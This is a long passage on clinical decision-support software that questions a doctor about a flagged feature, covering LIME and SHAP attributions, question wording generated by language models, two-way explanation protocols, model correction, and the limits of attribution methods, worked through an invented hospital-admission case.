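In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) tested explanations phrased as questions. For this patient, the question might be "If the saturation is 91%, does it follow that the patient needs a bed?" This wording reveals the model's conclusion, so it suits a doctor who has already seen the 0.69.

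A more specific question is more likely to bring up the fact the doctor missed, but it also reveals more about the model. If the software also asks questions in some cases where the doctor and the model agree, to hide the model's output, it must word those questions in the same way. If "despite" appeared only after disagreements, doctors would soon learn that it meant the model disagreed. "What part did the oxygen saturation of 91% play in your decision?" works whether or not the model agrees with the doctor.

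### The low-back-pain prototype

The most developed example of such questions comes from the treatment of chronic low back pain. In March 2026, Fischer and colleagues reported building a web-based replica of a decision-support system that clinicians have used for several years. It shows bar charts of how likely each of three treatments is to succeed or fail for a patient. They added a question next to these predictions.

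The questions come from altering the patient's data and observing how the predictions change. One question uses a counterfactual. The software computes predictions for every possible combination of features, and the clinician chooses a treatment and whether its predicted effectiveness should go up or down. The software then looks for the combination with the smallest change in the patient's data and the largest effect on the prediction.

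Trying every combination is practical only for small models. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, and thirty have more than a billion. The two aims can also conflict. For the invented patient, resetting the saturation to its average lowers the model's probability from 0.69 to 0.43, and resetting the breathing rate as well lowers it to 0.29. A designer has to decide whether the extra effect justifies a second change. For a question about one feature, the simplest rule is to allow only one change and choose the one with the largest effect.

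The prototype has five questions, most of them with a sentence of supporting data:

- Is the patient's age of 47 relevant here? The patient is approaching the system's "red-flag" threshold of 50, and age correlates with the effect of surgery.
- When did the patient have the earlier operation, and where on the spine? Previous operations reduce the effect of surgery by 15% to 25%.
- How confident are you about your decision? The most effective treatment is surgery at 59.92%, and the confidence of that prediction is 42.58%.
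- Does the prediction change your initial judgment, and if so, why?
- Is it possible to change the patient's expected recovery from "no" to "yes"? The expected effectiveness of surgery would rise by 22.92%, from 23.40% to 46.32%.

The question about the earlier operation seems the best of the five. The system's data include the patient's surgery but not its date, so the clinician can add something the prediction lacks. The question about changing one's initial judgment uses no patient data, so the software could ask it about any patient.

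The supporting sentences follow a suggestion from the surgeon who commented on the taxonomy. The surgeon thought a brief reason would encourage people to take a question seriously, and it probably would. But the reasons here contain the system's predictions. That is harmless in a prototype that already displays them, but if the system were meant to hide the model's output, a sentence such as "This reading triples the odds of admission" for the invented patient would reveal it.

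The figures are also easy to misread. The rise from 23.40% to 46.32% is an increase of 22.92 percentage points, but it also nearly doubles the predicted effectiveness. A reader can work that out because the question gives both figures, whereas the 15% to 25% reduction comes without a starting figure. If surgery would otherwise have a 60% chance of success, the reduction could mean a fall to between 35% and 45%, or to between 45% and 51%. In the question about confidence, a clinician has to distinguish a 59.92% chance of success from 42.58% confidence in that figure. The two decimal places also suggest a precision that predictions about back pain are unlikely to have.

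The question about expected recovery suggests that changing the patient's expectations would make surgery work better, but the result shows only that the software's prediction would be higher for a patient with different expectations. The same wording could mislead the doctor in the admission case. Oxygen through a mask might raise the patient's saturation to 96%, which would lower the model's probability of admission to 0.38 without making the patient's lungs any healthier. A safer wording is "The prediction would be higher for a patient who expected to recover."

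### What the clinicians thought

In interviews with Fischer and colleagues, the six spine specialists generally doubted that the questions would help them much. They already considered previous operations as part of their standard reasoning, and they thought the patient's age was less important.

They were more positive about some other uses, besides reminding tired clinicians and helping novices. The questions could start a conversation with the patient or make a clinician consider a less probable option. They could also show how the system works. For example, the system gives a lot of weight to an earlier operation, but a clinician might disregard one from 20 years ago. A novice who learned this from a question would be less inclined to accept the prediction as it stands.

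From the interviews, Fischer and colleagues drew five characteristics of an effective question. It should:

1. fit the context;
2. address something that is not part of standard reasoning;
3. be answerable and actionable;
4. come at the right time;
5. not demand too much.

Asking what part the 91% oxygen saturation played meets most of these criteria reasonably well. The question concerns this patient, the doctor can repeat the measurement, and a short answer is enough. The timing is also right if the question appears before the patient leaves. But doctors check oxygen saturation routinely, so the question fails the criterion about standard reasoning, and the spine specialists would probably have made the same complaint.

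Better wording can partly solve this. Doctors routinely look at the saturation, but a busy doctor may not compare it with the patient's earlier readings. The software can therefore keep the feature it selected and ask how the saturation compares with the last visit. The spine prototype similarly asks for the date of an operation that the clinician already knows about.

These five characteristics are what six people said they wanted. Nobody has shown that questions with all five lead to better decisions. Some of the characteristics may even work against that aim, because a question that is pleasant and quick to answer may change nothing. Fischer and colleagues published their account of the interviews, and of their method of generating questions with a language model, in a short workshop paper. *Questions Can Provide Insights and Function as Reminders*, which covers the interviews in full,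 and *From Explanations to Questions*, which covers the method, were then manuscripts submitted for publication.

### Having a language model write the question

The prototype's questions follow fixed patterns. For more flexibility, Fischer and colleagues propose a pipeline in which software writes a new question for each case:

1. The decision-support system predicts the most effective treatment.
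2. LIME, the method that fits a simple model around one case, gives each feature a contribution for or against that prediction.
3. The software inserts the prediction and the two lists of features into a prompt.
4. A language model running locally turns the prompt into a question.

The example prompt lists the treatment likely to be most effective, then the features for and against it. It instructs the language model to write a concise question that makes the decision-maker reflect on why they would choose this treatment despite the reasons against it. One resulting question was why the clinician would "prioritize conservative care despite concerns about recovery expectation, prior surgery, and neuromuscular conditions".

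This is a leading question, as the prompt requires. It also names three features in one sentence without giving their values, so the clinician has to look up the patient's recovery expectation. Its advantage is that it challenges the system's own recommendation, so a clinician who was about to accept conservative care without much thought has to consider three reasons not to.

That makes the pipeline a tool against overreliance, because its questions challenge the model's recommendation. For a doctor who already disagrees with the model, the same prompt would produce the wrong question. The model predicts admission for the invented patient, and the features against that prediction are the carer and the absence of fever. The language model would generate a question about why the doctor would admit the patient despite those two facts, when the doctor has just decided to send the patient home.

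To question a dissenting expert, the software has to replace the prediction in the prompt with the expert's decision, and the features against the prediction with the features against that decision. It should give the language model only the feature it has selected and that feature's value. It can also leave out the predictive model's output, so that the language model can't repeat the probability. The language model could still guess what was predicted, since an oxygen saturation of 91% and a decision to send the patient home make the objection fairly obvious.

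Fischer and colleagues noticed that a few of the generated questions mentioned variables that were not in their patient data, such as haemoglobin. In their 2025 taxonomy, they had already advised against using language models because the questions could be irrelevant and unreliable. They now suggest retrieval-augmented generation, in which the language model receives relevant documents along with the prompt. This could make the questions better informed about back pain, but it seems a poor way to stop invented variables, because the documents would mention many more things that are not in the patient's record. Comparing each question with the list of features is simpler and addresses the problem directly.

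The clinician would assume that a question about haemoglobin came from something the software had found in the patient's data, when the language model had added it because such words often occur in medical text. The question might still be a good one, since anaemia can matter before an operation and a colleague could reasonably ask about it.

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) contrasts LIME and SHAP, which produce explanations from a model's actual behaviour, with language models that explain their own answers. A language model doing this only generates more text, and nothing ties that text to the process that produced the answer. Sarkar still thinks such text can be useful for prompting people to think critically. In Fischer and colleagues' pipeline, the language model explains a different model and gets the facts from LIME, so the question is based on that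 model's behaviour as long as the language model adds nothing. If a designer left LIME out and asked a language model why the patient might need a bed, the answer could be medically sensible but unrelated to the 0.69.

Besides invention, *Explaining decisions one conversation at a time* (2026) warns of oversimplification and conflict avoidance when language models explain decisions. Conflict avoidance matters particularly when questioning an expert who disagrees. A language model that tends to agree with people could praise the doctor's judgment so much while asking the oxygen question that the doctor sees no reason to reconsider.

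### Fixed templates or generated text

Instead of a language model, the designer can word the question with a template, such as "What part did the [feature] of [value] play in your decision?" The result can be stiff, but it contains nothing the designer didn't put there.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared templates with generated text as ways to put attributions into words. For three language models that answered questions about a passage, an attribution method found the parts of the passage that most influenced each answer. Either a template quoted the most influential sentence or word, or another language model, instructed to add nothing, turned the same kind of evidence into a fluent sentence. A separate language model, acting as judge, then tried to predict how the original model would answer a different question about the same passage, with and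 without the explanation.

Templates that quoted a whole sentence raised the judge's rate of exactly correct predictions by 9.9 to 16.9 percentage points, depending on the model. The fluent versions raised it by only 1.7 to 2.4 points, evidently because the rewriting lost information and fluency did not make up for it. Templates that quoted single words barely changed the rate, with effects ranging from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 0.6.

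Hong and Roth studied passages of text and used a language model as the reader, so their numbers don't apply to a doctor reading about a patient. They also measured how well an explanation helped someone predict a model's behavior, while a question is meant to make an expert reconsider a decision. Still, the weak result for single words is a reason to give the doctor more than a feature's name. "Oxygen saturation of 91%, measured at rest" is far more informative than "oxygen saturation".

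The best argument for generated text is that it makes the questions more varied. In *Supporting Reflection and Forward Looking Reasoning*, a poster about the project, Fischer (2026) expects that people might abandon the tool if it keeps asking the same questions. But changing what the software asks about is likely to help more than changing the wording.

There is also little reason to turn the question into a chat. Fischer's poster allows a follow-up question but says the aim is not a chatbot. *LLM-Mediated XAI Explanations* (2026) found that people doing a different task, judging possible misinformation, rarely used the conversational function because they saw no clear benefit and feared it would confuse them.

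The admission model has five features, so five templates cover every possible question in the neutral form. A few doctors could read and approve them all in ten minutes. A language model becomes more useful when there are hundreds of features, or when the question must account for reasons the doctor wrote in free text. Even then, it can draft the templates before the software goes into use, and clinicians can correct them. This keeps most of the benefit of using a language model and follows the 2025 taxonomy's advice that designers and experts write the questions together.

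### Checking the wording

If a language model does write questions during use, the software should check each one against the patient's record and the local explanation before the doctor sees it:

1. The question names the selected feature and no other facts about the patient. Haemoglobin would fail here.
2. The value and the unit match the record.
3. Words such as "low" and "fast" agree with a clinical reference range.
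4. If the question implies that the feature counts against the doctor's decision, the feature's contrast score is positive.
5. The question doesn't mention the model's option, its probability or its threshold.

The reference range and the contrast score need separate checks because they can suggest different adjectives for the same value. Past patients had an average saturation of 95.2%, so the logistic regression would give a saturation of 95% a tiny positive attribution, about 0.05 towards admission. If the doctor sends that patient home, the saturation is an opposing feature. A saturation of 95% is normal, but software that chose its adjective by the sign of the attribution would call it low.

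Negative findings can also cause mistakes. A generated question can easily turn "no fever" into "the patient's fever". A check that only compares feature names would miss this error, because fever is a feature in the explanation.

Loose matching of synonyms is just as risky. A language model could plausibly turn "breathing rate 24" into "breathlessness", and a check that allows many synonyms would pass it. But the invented patient crossed the room without getting breathless, which was one of the doctor's reasons for sending them home. The question would then be wrong about something on which the doctor has better information than the model. It is safer to require the feature's approved name and exact value, and to use the fixed template whenever a generated question fails this check.

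## Acting on the expert's answer

The doctor has decided to send the patient home, and the software has prompted the doctor to explain what part the oxygen saturation of 91% played in that decision. The doctor replies that the patient has chronic lung disease and that 91% is their usual level. The right next step depends on what kind of answer this is.

### Five kinds of answer

| The doctor... | Example | The decision | The data and the model |
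|---|---|---|---|
| overlooked the feature | "I misread it as 97%." | The doctor decides again | No change |
| weighed it and found it outweighed | "It worries me, but a night on the ward worries me more." | Stands | No change |
| knows the recorded value is wrong | "The probe was slipping off a cold finger." | Waits for a new reading | Correct the record and run the model again |
| knows something the model was not given | "91% is normal for this patient." | Stands if the fact is right | Log a missing variable |
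| rejects the feature as irrelevant | "Age has nothing to do with it." | Stands | Refer the claim to the people who maintain the model |

A doctor who overlooked the reading doesn't have to change their decision. After considering it, they may still conclude that the patient can go home. The software should ask for a new decision and accept either answer, because treating "I missed that" as agreement to admit the patient would turn the question into a recommendation.

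The answer "outweighed" does not show that the model is wrong. The doctor may give more weight than the model does to the absence of fever, which the model has already used. Only the outcomes of many similar patients can show which weighting is better. The doctor may also weigh the harms differently.

If the recorded value is wrong, correcting it may end the disagreement. A repeat reading of 95% would lower the model's probability to 0.44. A repeat reading of 93% would lower it only to 0.57, and the breathing rate would then be the largest opposing feature, by a small margin. Software that restarted after every correction could end up asking about every value in the chart, which is one reason to limit the number of questions.

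A doctor who calls age irrelevant is making a claim about patients in general. One conversation about one patient is weak evidence for it.

Some replies will fit none of these classes. A busy doctor may type "noted" or, like many of the students in Trento, not reply at all. The software should log either as no answer, because neither shows that the doctor agrees. Doctors may also say they weighed a reading rather than admit they missed it, so the number who report an oversight is probably too low.

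The doctor can pick the class from a short list, or a language model can classify a free-text reply. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, built a similar classifier for discussions about university applicants. They collected 226 statements from 30 people and refined a language model's instructions until it identified a statement's theme correctly 96% of the time. At that rate, one reply in 25 would go into the wrong class. A list of five options seems safer, and picking one takes a few seconds.

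### What the reply changes for this patient

The doctor's reply belongs to the fourth class, and someone can check it against readings from earlier visits. If those were 90% to 92%, the doctor is right. If they were 96%, the patient has got worse and the case for admission is stronger than it looked.

If the records confirm the reply, the patient's own normal saturation was a better comparison than the average of past patients, 95.2%, which the model used. Treating the saturation as unremarkable removes its contribution of 1.1 and lowers the probability to 0.43. This correction is only rough, because chronic lung disease may itself make admission more likely.

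With a threshold of 0.5, the disagreement is over. If the threshold is 0.25, the disagreement remains but the oxygen reading no longer explains it, so the software could reasonably ask the expert whether 24 breaths a minute is also normal for this patient.

The decision stands, and the hospital has learned that its model lacks a variable. The model's five features can't distinguish this patient from one whose saturation is normally 97% and has just dropped to 91%.

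### The two-way intelligibility protocol

Most explanation tools pass information from the model to the person and make no use of the person's reply. Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera (2022), in *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message*, argued that each side should be able to inspect the other's explanations and respond to them. Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), in *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain*, turned this idea into a protocol called PXP. Each message contains a prediction, an explanation and a tag. The receiver of a message chooses the tag for its reply by comparing its own prediction and explanation with the sender's.

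| | Explanations agree | Explanations disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictions match** | Ratify | Revise or refute |
| **Predictions differ** | Revise or refute | Reject |

When the table gives two tags, the receiver first tries to learn from the message. If its updated prediction and explanation both agree with the sender's, it revises. Otherwise it refutes.

An exchange is "one-way intelligible" for a participant if that participant sends at least one ratification or revision and no rejections. It is "two-way intelligible" if this holds for both participants.

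For the invented patient, suppose that two explanations agree when they name the same deciding feature. The exchange could go like this:

1. The doctor opens with "send home" and gives no explanation.
2. The protocol requires a refutation whenever the opening message lacks an explanation, so the model replies "admit, because the saturation is 91%".
3. The doctor also considers the saturation decisive, but as the patient's normal level. The explanations agree and the predictions differ. The doctor isn't persuaded, and refutes.
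4. The model learns from the message, changes its prediction to "send home" and revises.
5. The doctor ratifies and ends the exchange.

This exchange is two-way intelligible. But the real admission model can't carry out step 4, because it has no input for a patient's usual saturation. It would refute again with the same explanation, and the exchange would end without a ratification or revision from either side. By the definition, neither participant would have found the other intelligible, even though the doctor understood the model's explanation well enough to say what was missing from it. Baskar and colleagues recognise that a refutation tag alone can't show whether its sender understood the explanation and disagreed, or didn't understand it.

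Under a stricter test of agreement, the explanations must also agree on which decision the saturation supports. The doctor and the model then disagree about everything, so the doctor's tag is a rejection. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a survey of protocols for software agents, describes a rejection as a "fundamental semantic misalignment". That description fits poorly here, because the doctor could not have given a more useful reply.

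The definition also affects how people read data. In one study, a radiologist assessed a model's explanations for 30 chest X-rays and found 17 sufficient and 13 incomplete or incorrect. Srinvasan and colleagues took a refutation as proof that the radiologist had understood the explanation, so they counted the 13 as intelligible and drew no conclusion about the 17. Under the later definition, Baskar and colleagues counted the 17 and excluded the 13. The tags are convenient for logging an exchange, but the five classes should be used to decide what to do with a doctor's answer.

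PXP also sends the model's prediction with every message. To hide the recommendation, software would have to leave the prediction out of step 2 and turn the explanation into a question.

### The protocol with a language model

*Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol* (Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which one participant is a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model diagnosed 20 chest X-rays and proposed ways to synthesise 20 drug molecules. For the X-rays, a database of radiologists' diagnoses and reports stood in for the human. Chemists assessed the molecules.

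Between 17 and 19 of every 20 exchanges were two-way intelligible. In one set of 20 molecules, the chemist and the language model agreed on eight within three messages and on another seven after some refutations and revisions.

These high rates are partly due to looser rules. In this version, a participant revises whenever its own answer changes, even if it doesn't move to the other side's view, and neither side can reject until the exchange has passed a minimum length. The results also provide little evidence about whether experts change their minds. The X-ray database couldn't revise anything, and even with the chemists, no exchange met the strictest standard for the human side, which requires at least one revision and no refutations.

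A language model that accepts an expert's correction doesn't necessarily become more accurate. In the controlled experiments, the model could revise its answers only if the change improved its accuracy on a separate set of cases. Mestha and colleagues left out this check when the chemists worked with the model directly. The model still revised its answers in response to the chemists, but its performance didn't reliably improve.

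### Arguing about one feature at a time

PXP compares whole explanations, while other designs let the two sides disagree about one feature and agree about the rest, which is closer to what happened with the oxygen reading.

Rago, Li and Toni (2023), in *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges*, represent each side's reasoning as a tree of arguments that support or attack one another. Each argument has a starting strength between 0 and 1, which its supporters and attackers then raise or lower. With one common rule, an argument with starting strength s ends up with

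s + (1 − s) × (support − attack) if the support is stronger, and
s − s × (attack − support) if the attack is stronger.

The two sides take turns adding arguments. Whoever receives a new argument decides how much strength to give it. The conflict is resolved when the main claim's strength is above 0.5 for both sides or below 0.5 for both.

Suppose the claim that the patient needs a bed starts with a strength of 0.5. Low saturation supports the claim with strength 0.6 and the absence of fever attacks it with strength 0.3, which brings the claim to 0.65. The doctor then attacks the saturation argument by saying that 91% is normal for this patient. If the machine gives the doctor's argument a strength of 0.8, the saturation argument falls to 0.12 and the claim to 0.41, so the machine's answer now matches the doctor's. If it gives the doctor's argument a strength of 0.2, the claim falls only to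 0.59 and the conflict remains.

So the outcome depends on how much weight the machine gives the doctor's answer. Rago and colleagues have the designer set this weight as a constant, from 0 for a machine that can't learn from people to 1 for one that accepts everything they tell it. One constant is too crude for a clinic, because the patient's usual saturation, which the software can find in the record, should get far more weight than a doctor's impression that the patient looks well.

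The method also assumes that both sides agree on whether one argument supports or attacks another. This assumption fails when the doctor and the model disagree about whether the patient's age counts for or against the decision. Rago and colleagues tested their designs only with simulated participants, so their results show how conflicts might end but not whether the decisions would be right. In those simulations, the strongest argument was not always the most effective one.

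Ma and colleagues tested a related design with people. Their system first asks the person how much each feature raises or lowers an applicant's chance of admission to a graduate programme. It then shows the model's figures, which are Shapley values converted to percentages. For example, the model might give an applicant's grades +13% and the person −5%. A language model starts a discussion of the differences. After each round, the person can update their figure, keep it or continue the discussion, and the system can change its figures too.

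Ma and colleagues recruited people online who had been admitted to a graduate programme. They trained a linear model on part of a synthetic set of 100 applicant profiles, and it was right about 80% of the time on the rest. For the experiment, they chose difficult applicants for whom both the model and people were right only about half the time. Participants who discussed their differences with the system made more accurate decisions than those who saw an ordinary explanation, and were better at judging when to rely on the model.

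That result is encouraging, but the study used hard cases and no professionals. Ma and colleagues think deliberation may be unnecessary when either side is already very good at the task. Deliberation also takes much more work than answering a single question, because the doctor would have to put a number on each of the patient's five features before the discussion began.

The way the system updates its figures is a further problem. A language model scores the person's argument on nine qualities, including clarity, depth and use of evidence, and the score helps determine how far the figures move. "His usual is 91" would probably score poorly for depth, yet it settles the question about the oxygen reading. A long, well-organised argument from a doctor who is wrong might score much higher. In a clinic, the software should check the stated fact, regardless of how well the doctor argues.

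### When to stop, and who has the last word

Any exchange between a doctor and a machine needs a limit, because the machine can continue indefinitely. PXP never ends if both sides keep refuting each other, so Baskar and colleagues add a version that limits how often a refutation can repeat. Mestha and colleagues end the exchange when both sides ratify, when either rejects, or after ten messages. Ten messages are far too many for a doctor who has about three minutes for each patient.

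Agreement is also a bad condition for stopping. If the exchange continues until the doctor and the model agree, and the model can't learn the missing fact, the doctor can finish only by giving in. This is why a simulated expert that was always correct did so badly in the tests of FRANK. The exchange should end once the doctor answers, even if the two still disagree.

For the admission software, these rules seem workable:

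1. Ask one question. Ask another only if the reply changes the data or removes the feature, and the disagreement remains.
2. Never ask about the same feature twice.
3. Stop as soon as the doctor confirms or changes the decision.
4. If the doctor is still unsure, suggest a colleague's opinion instead of a third question.

The limit on the software's questions should not apply to the doctor's. For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues interviewed 14 doctors and 12 policy researchers who used explanation tools, and 24 of the 26 disliked being unable to follow up on an explanation. A doctor should be able to find out what the software compared the 91% with. If the answer would reveal the model's output, the doctor should ideally record a final decision first.

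The doctor makes the final decision about the patient's care. Srinvasan and colleagues suggest ranking the human above the machine, and an "oracle", a source of correct answers, above both. In a hospital, the closest thing to an oracle is the patient's eventual outcome. The outcome comes too late to inform the doctor's decision, but it should outrank the doctor's explanation in deciding whether to change the model.

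### Correcting the model

The simplest way to use an expert's corrections is to write them into the model as rules. PEIRS, a system from the early 1990s that interpreted laboratory results, did this. A pathologist read each conclusion and the rules behind it and corrected any errors, and the system then added or changed a rule. According to Baskar and colleagues, PEIRS grew from about 200 rules to 950 in roughly 120 working days. It interpreted around 500 reports a day, and both its conclusion and its reasons were right about 92% of the time.

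PEIRS's rules could use only features chosen at the start and combinations of them, so no rule could separate two patients who needed different conclusions but had identical values for those features. The admission model has the same limit because its features don't include a patient's usual saturation. If the hospital simply added the invented patient to the training data as someone who didn't need a bed, the model could only learn to give less weight to low saturation in general, which would be dangerous for patients whose saturation has just fallen.

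The remedy is to add the variable to the model and collect it for every patient. If doctors entered a patient's usual saturation only when the software questioned them about sending someone home, the presence of a value would predict that the patient went home. The retrained model could learn that pattern, even though it reflects how the data were collected rather than the patient's health.

Explanatory interactive learning deals with a different fault, in which the model gives the right answer for the wrong reason. Ordinary training can't correct this because the predicted label is already right. The model's prediction was correct for 21 of the radiologist's 30 X-rays, but the explanation was incomplete or incorrect for four of those 21.

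CAIPI, which Stefano Teso and Kristian Kersting introduced in 2019, shows a person the model's prediction for a case and a LIME explanation of it. If the prediction is right but the explanation relies on an irrelevant feature, the person marks that feature. The program then makes copies of the case with the same label but different values for the marked feature, and trains the model on them.

Suppose the hospital's data included the serial number of the oximeter. One oximeter stays in the bay for the sickest patients, so the model learns that its serial number predicts admission. A doctor marks the serial number as irrelevant. The program then adds copies of a patient's record with other serial numbers, all labelled as needing a bed, and the model learns to ignore the number.

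Software that questions doctors only when they disagree with the model would rarely find such faults, because right answers reached for wrong reasons turn up when the doctor and the model agree. The random sample of agreements that helps to hide the model's output would also help to find these faults.

### Training on a rationalisation

CAIPI works well if the marked feature is irrelevant, but if the expert is wrong about that, each copy repeats the mistake. Suppose the invented patient does well at home and the doctor insists that age had nothing to do with it. The program might then add a made-up 95-year-old with the same readings, labelled as not needing a bed, even though the same doctor might well have admitted such a patient.

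Baskar and colleagues point out that explanatory interactive learning has no step in which the machine refutes the person's explanation or the person revises their view. Like skeptical learning, it treats the person's correction as final. But experts differ, and Srinvasan and colleagues report that a second radiologist who assessed the model's explanations of the X-rays did not refute the same ones as the first.

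A doctor who has already committed to a decision also has a motive to defend it. The invented doctor gave three reasons at first and mentioned chronic lung disease only after the question. The doctor may have thought it too obvious to write down, or may have found it afterwards while looking for a justification.

This hardly matters when the doctor points to a missing variable. The patient either has chronic lung disease or doesn't, and earlier readings can confirm the 91% regardless of what the doctor was thinking at the time. When a doctor says they considered the reading but gave other evidence more weight, there is no similar fact to check, so that reply makes poor training data, though it may still help the doctor.

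The hospital should therefore use replies mainly as suggestions about what to investigate. If several doctors independently reject the same feature, the model's maintainers can test it without that feature. A specific counterexample is more useful than a general objection. Srinvasan and colleagues distinguish an explanation that is too general, because it covers a case with a different correct answer, from one that is too specific, because it misses a case with the same answer. "Saturation of 91% means admission" is too general if a patient with the same reading recovered at home. Labels should come from patients' outcomes, and a new version of the model should replace the old one only if it does better on cases it hasn't seen.

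### What to record

PXP stores each prediction and explanation with its provenance, meaning where it came from. Mestha and colleagues also keep the order of the messages and who sent each one. A hospital needs more than that to reconstruct a decision months later:

- the patient's data as they stood when the doctor decided, and any later correction;
- the doctor's decision and reasons before the question;
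- the model's version, output and threshold, with the attributions and the method that produced them;
- the exact wording of the question, and the doctor's reply in their own words as well as its class;
- the source of any new fact, such as an earlier reading, and whether anyone checked it;
- the final decision, and later what happened to the patient.

The record needs separate fields for the doctor's reasons before and after the question. If the reply overwrote the original reasons, chronic lung disease would look like part of the doctor's thinking from the start, and nobody could tell how often questions lead experts to give new reasons for decisions they had already made.

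Hospitals also have to decide who may read the record. A doctor who expects a manager or a lawyer to read "I missed the oxygen reading" will probably write "considered and outweighed" instead. The hospital would then lose the answers that best show whether its questions catch mistakes. It would help to give the people who maintain the model a copy without doctors' names, but the patient's record still has to show who made the decision and why.

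## When a flagged feature is not evidence against the expert

The question about the oxygen saturation rests on an inference: the reading moved the model towards admission, so it gives the doctor a reason to reconsider sending the patient home. This follows only if four things are true:

1. The explanation describes what the model computed.
2. The model is right to use the reading this way for patients like this one.
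3. The model and the doctor are answering the same question.
4. The doctor doesn't know anything relevant that the model lacks.

If each of these four conditions held in nine cases out of ten, independently of the others, all four would hold in only about two thirds of cases. A hospital needs only the model and a computer to test whether an explanation is faithful. The other three conditions depend on the patients, the records and the ward, and a better explanation method doesn't help with any of them.

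### Random copies, impossible patients and the reference group

LIME estimates attributions from randomly altered copies of the case, so two runs on the same patient can give different numbers. Suppose the hospital replaces its logistic regression with a random forest, and LIME on average gives the same attributions as before: 1.1 for the saturation, 0.6 for the breathing rate and 0.5 for the age. If each number varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the saturation almost always ranks first. But the age ranks above the breathing rate in 24% of runs, which matters if the doctor has already dealt with the saturation in the notes and the software has to select the next feature. Using four times as many copies would halve the standard deviation and cut these reversals to 8%.

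Repeated runs don't reveal an error that every run shares. They all use the same σ, which sets the size of the neighborhood LIME uses around the patient, so the software should also try half and double the usual value. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lists several proposed remedies for LIME's instability, including replacing the random copies with fixed ones. Two runs with fixed copies always agree, so comparing them is no longer a useful check.

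An explanation can also change sharply when the patient's data change slightly. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022), a short review, reports that methods based on altered copies are less consistent in this respect than methods based on gradients, which measure the model's response to tiny changes. The software can test for this by explaining the model's decision for the same patient again with saturations of 90% and 92%. A sharp change isn't always a fault, because a model that has learned a cut-off at 92% does treat the two saturations differently.

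Some of the copies describe patients who couldn't exist. If the hospital also records the day's lowest saturation, LIME may reset that value to an average 95% and leave the current reading at 91%, which is below the supposed lowest. The training data contained no such patient, so the model's output for this copy is close to arbitrary, but LIME still uses that output when fitting its attributions.

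Mihaila and colleagues work on the same problem in text, where deleting words turns "The movie was bad" into "movie bad". Their method uses a language model to fill the gaps with fluent words and leaves the words under study unchanged. On 150 test sentences, it scored between 34% and 135% higher than ordinary LIME, depending on the dataset. But the score measures agreement with the words human annotators marked as important, and a model may rely on words no human would mark. The test also included only sentences the classifier had labelled correctly. Explanations of the model's mistakes matter at least as much for questioning an expert, because in those cases a question could lead a doctor to abandon a good decision.

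Which feature leads can depend on the choice of reference group. The saturation gets 1.1 because the software compares 91% with the average of all past patients, 95.2%. If it used only patients from the lung clinic, who average 91.5% and otherwise resemble the rest, the saturation would get 0.13, the baseline would rise from −0.4 to about 0.56, and the total would still be 0.8. The breathing rate would become the leading opposing feature. Both explanations are accurate, since 91% is low for the hospital and ordinary for the lung clinic. Clinicians can check for this by computing the attributions with every reference group they consider sensible, and should be wary of a feature that leads with only one of them.

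### When two methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues measured how often explanation methods contradict each other. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 often encountered such contradictions. The researchers then applied six methods to models trained on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS reoffending data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning that features one method ranked high tended to rank low with the other. Random sampling doesn't explain this, because the researchers had increased the number of samples until the results stabilized.

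The disagreement was worse for news articles, which have many more features. For photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP shared 95% of their most important image regions, but the gradient-based methods, compared pixel by pixel, gave very different results. One pair had a rank correlation of 0.001, so their rankings were practically unrelated.

Two explanation methods can rank features differently without either being wrong. A gradient gives the model's response per unit of a feature, which for the logistic regression is just the weight: 0.26 per percentage point of saturation and 0.1 per breath a minute. If the hospital recorded breaths per second, the second weight would be 6 and breathing rate would rank first. A Shapley value doesn't depend on the units, because it multiplies the weight by the patient's distance from the average.

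So a second method is useful for revealing that explanations disagree but poor at showing which one is right. People seem to have few good ways to decide. In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed participants pairs of conflicting explanations, and about a third of the reasons for preferring one were that it matched the participant's intuition. Intuition would be a bad way to choose here, because a designer who expects doctors to overlook oxygen readings would keep choosing the method that flags them. In the same paper, 86% of responses described either an arbitrary rule for resolving such disagreements at work or no way of resolving them, though these responses came from only 14 people.

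LIME and SHAP also share a weakness, since both run the model on altered cases, which can describe patients who could not exist. Even when the two methods agree, both may have relied on the same impossible cases.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) contains the best-known negative result about attributions. It concerns methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus the baseline. It is linear if, for a model that adds up separate effects, each feature gets the attribution it would get alone.

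Suppose someone wants to know whether the model's output falls or rises as the saturation increases from 91%, and has only the attribution of 1.1 to go by. Take any rule for answering from that number. Its specificity is the chance of a correct answer when the output falls, and its sensitivity is the chance of a correct answer when the output rises, each for the least favourable model. The theorem is that

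specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss gives 0.5 for both, so no rule can be guaranteed to beat guessing.

The proof works because the attribution depends on the model's output for the reference group as well as for patients near 91%. One model's output might fall steadily as saturation rises, while another's might rise slightly between 88% and 94%, then drop sharply for healthier readings. Adjusting the size of that drop can give saturation an attribution of 1.1 in both models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any attribution and any behaviour near the patient, some model has both.

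The theorem applies only if the feature can take many values, some reference patients lie outside the range in question, and the type of model is flexible enough to take such shapes, as neural networks are. Linear models aren't that flexible, so the theorem doesn't apply to the logistic regression's attributions. It also doesn't apply to LIME, which isn't complete, or to gradients, which are reliable for small enough changes. The theorem describes the worst case, so it leaves open whether the models people actually train behave better.

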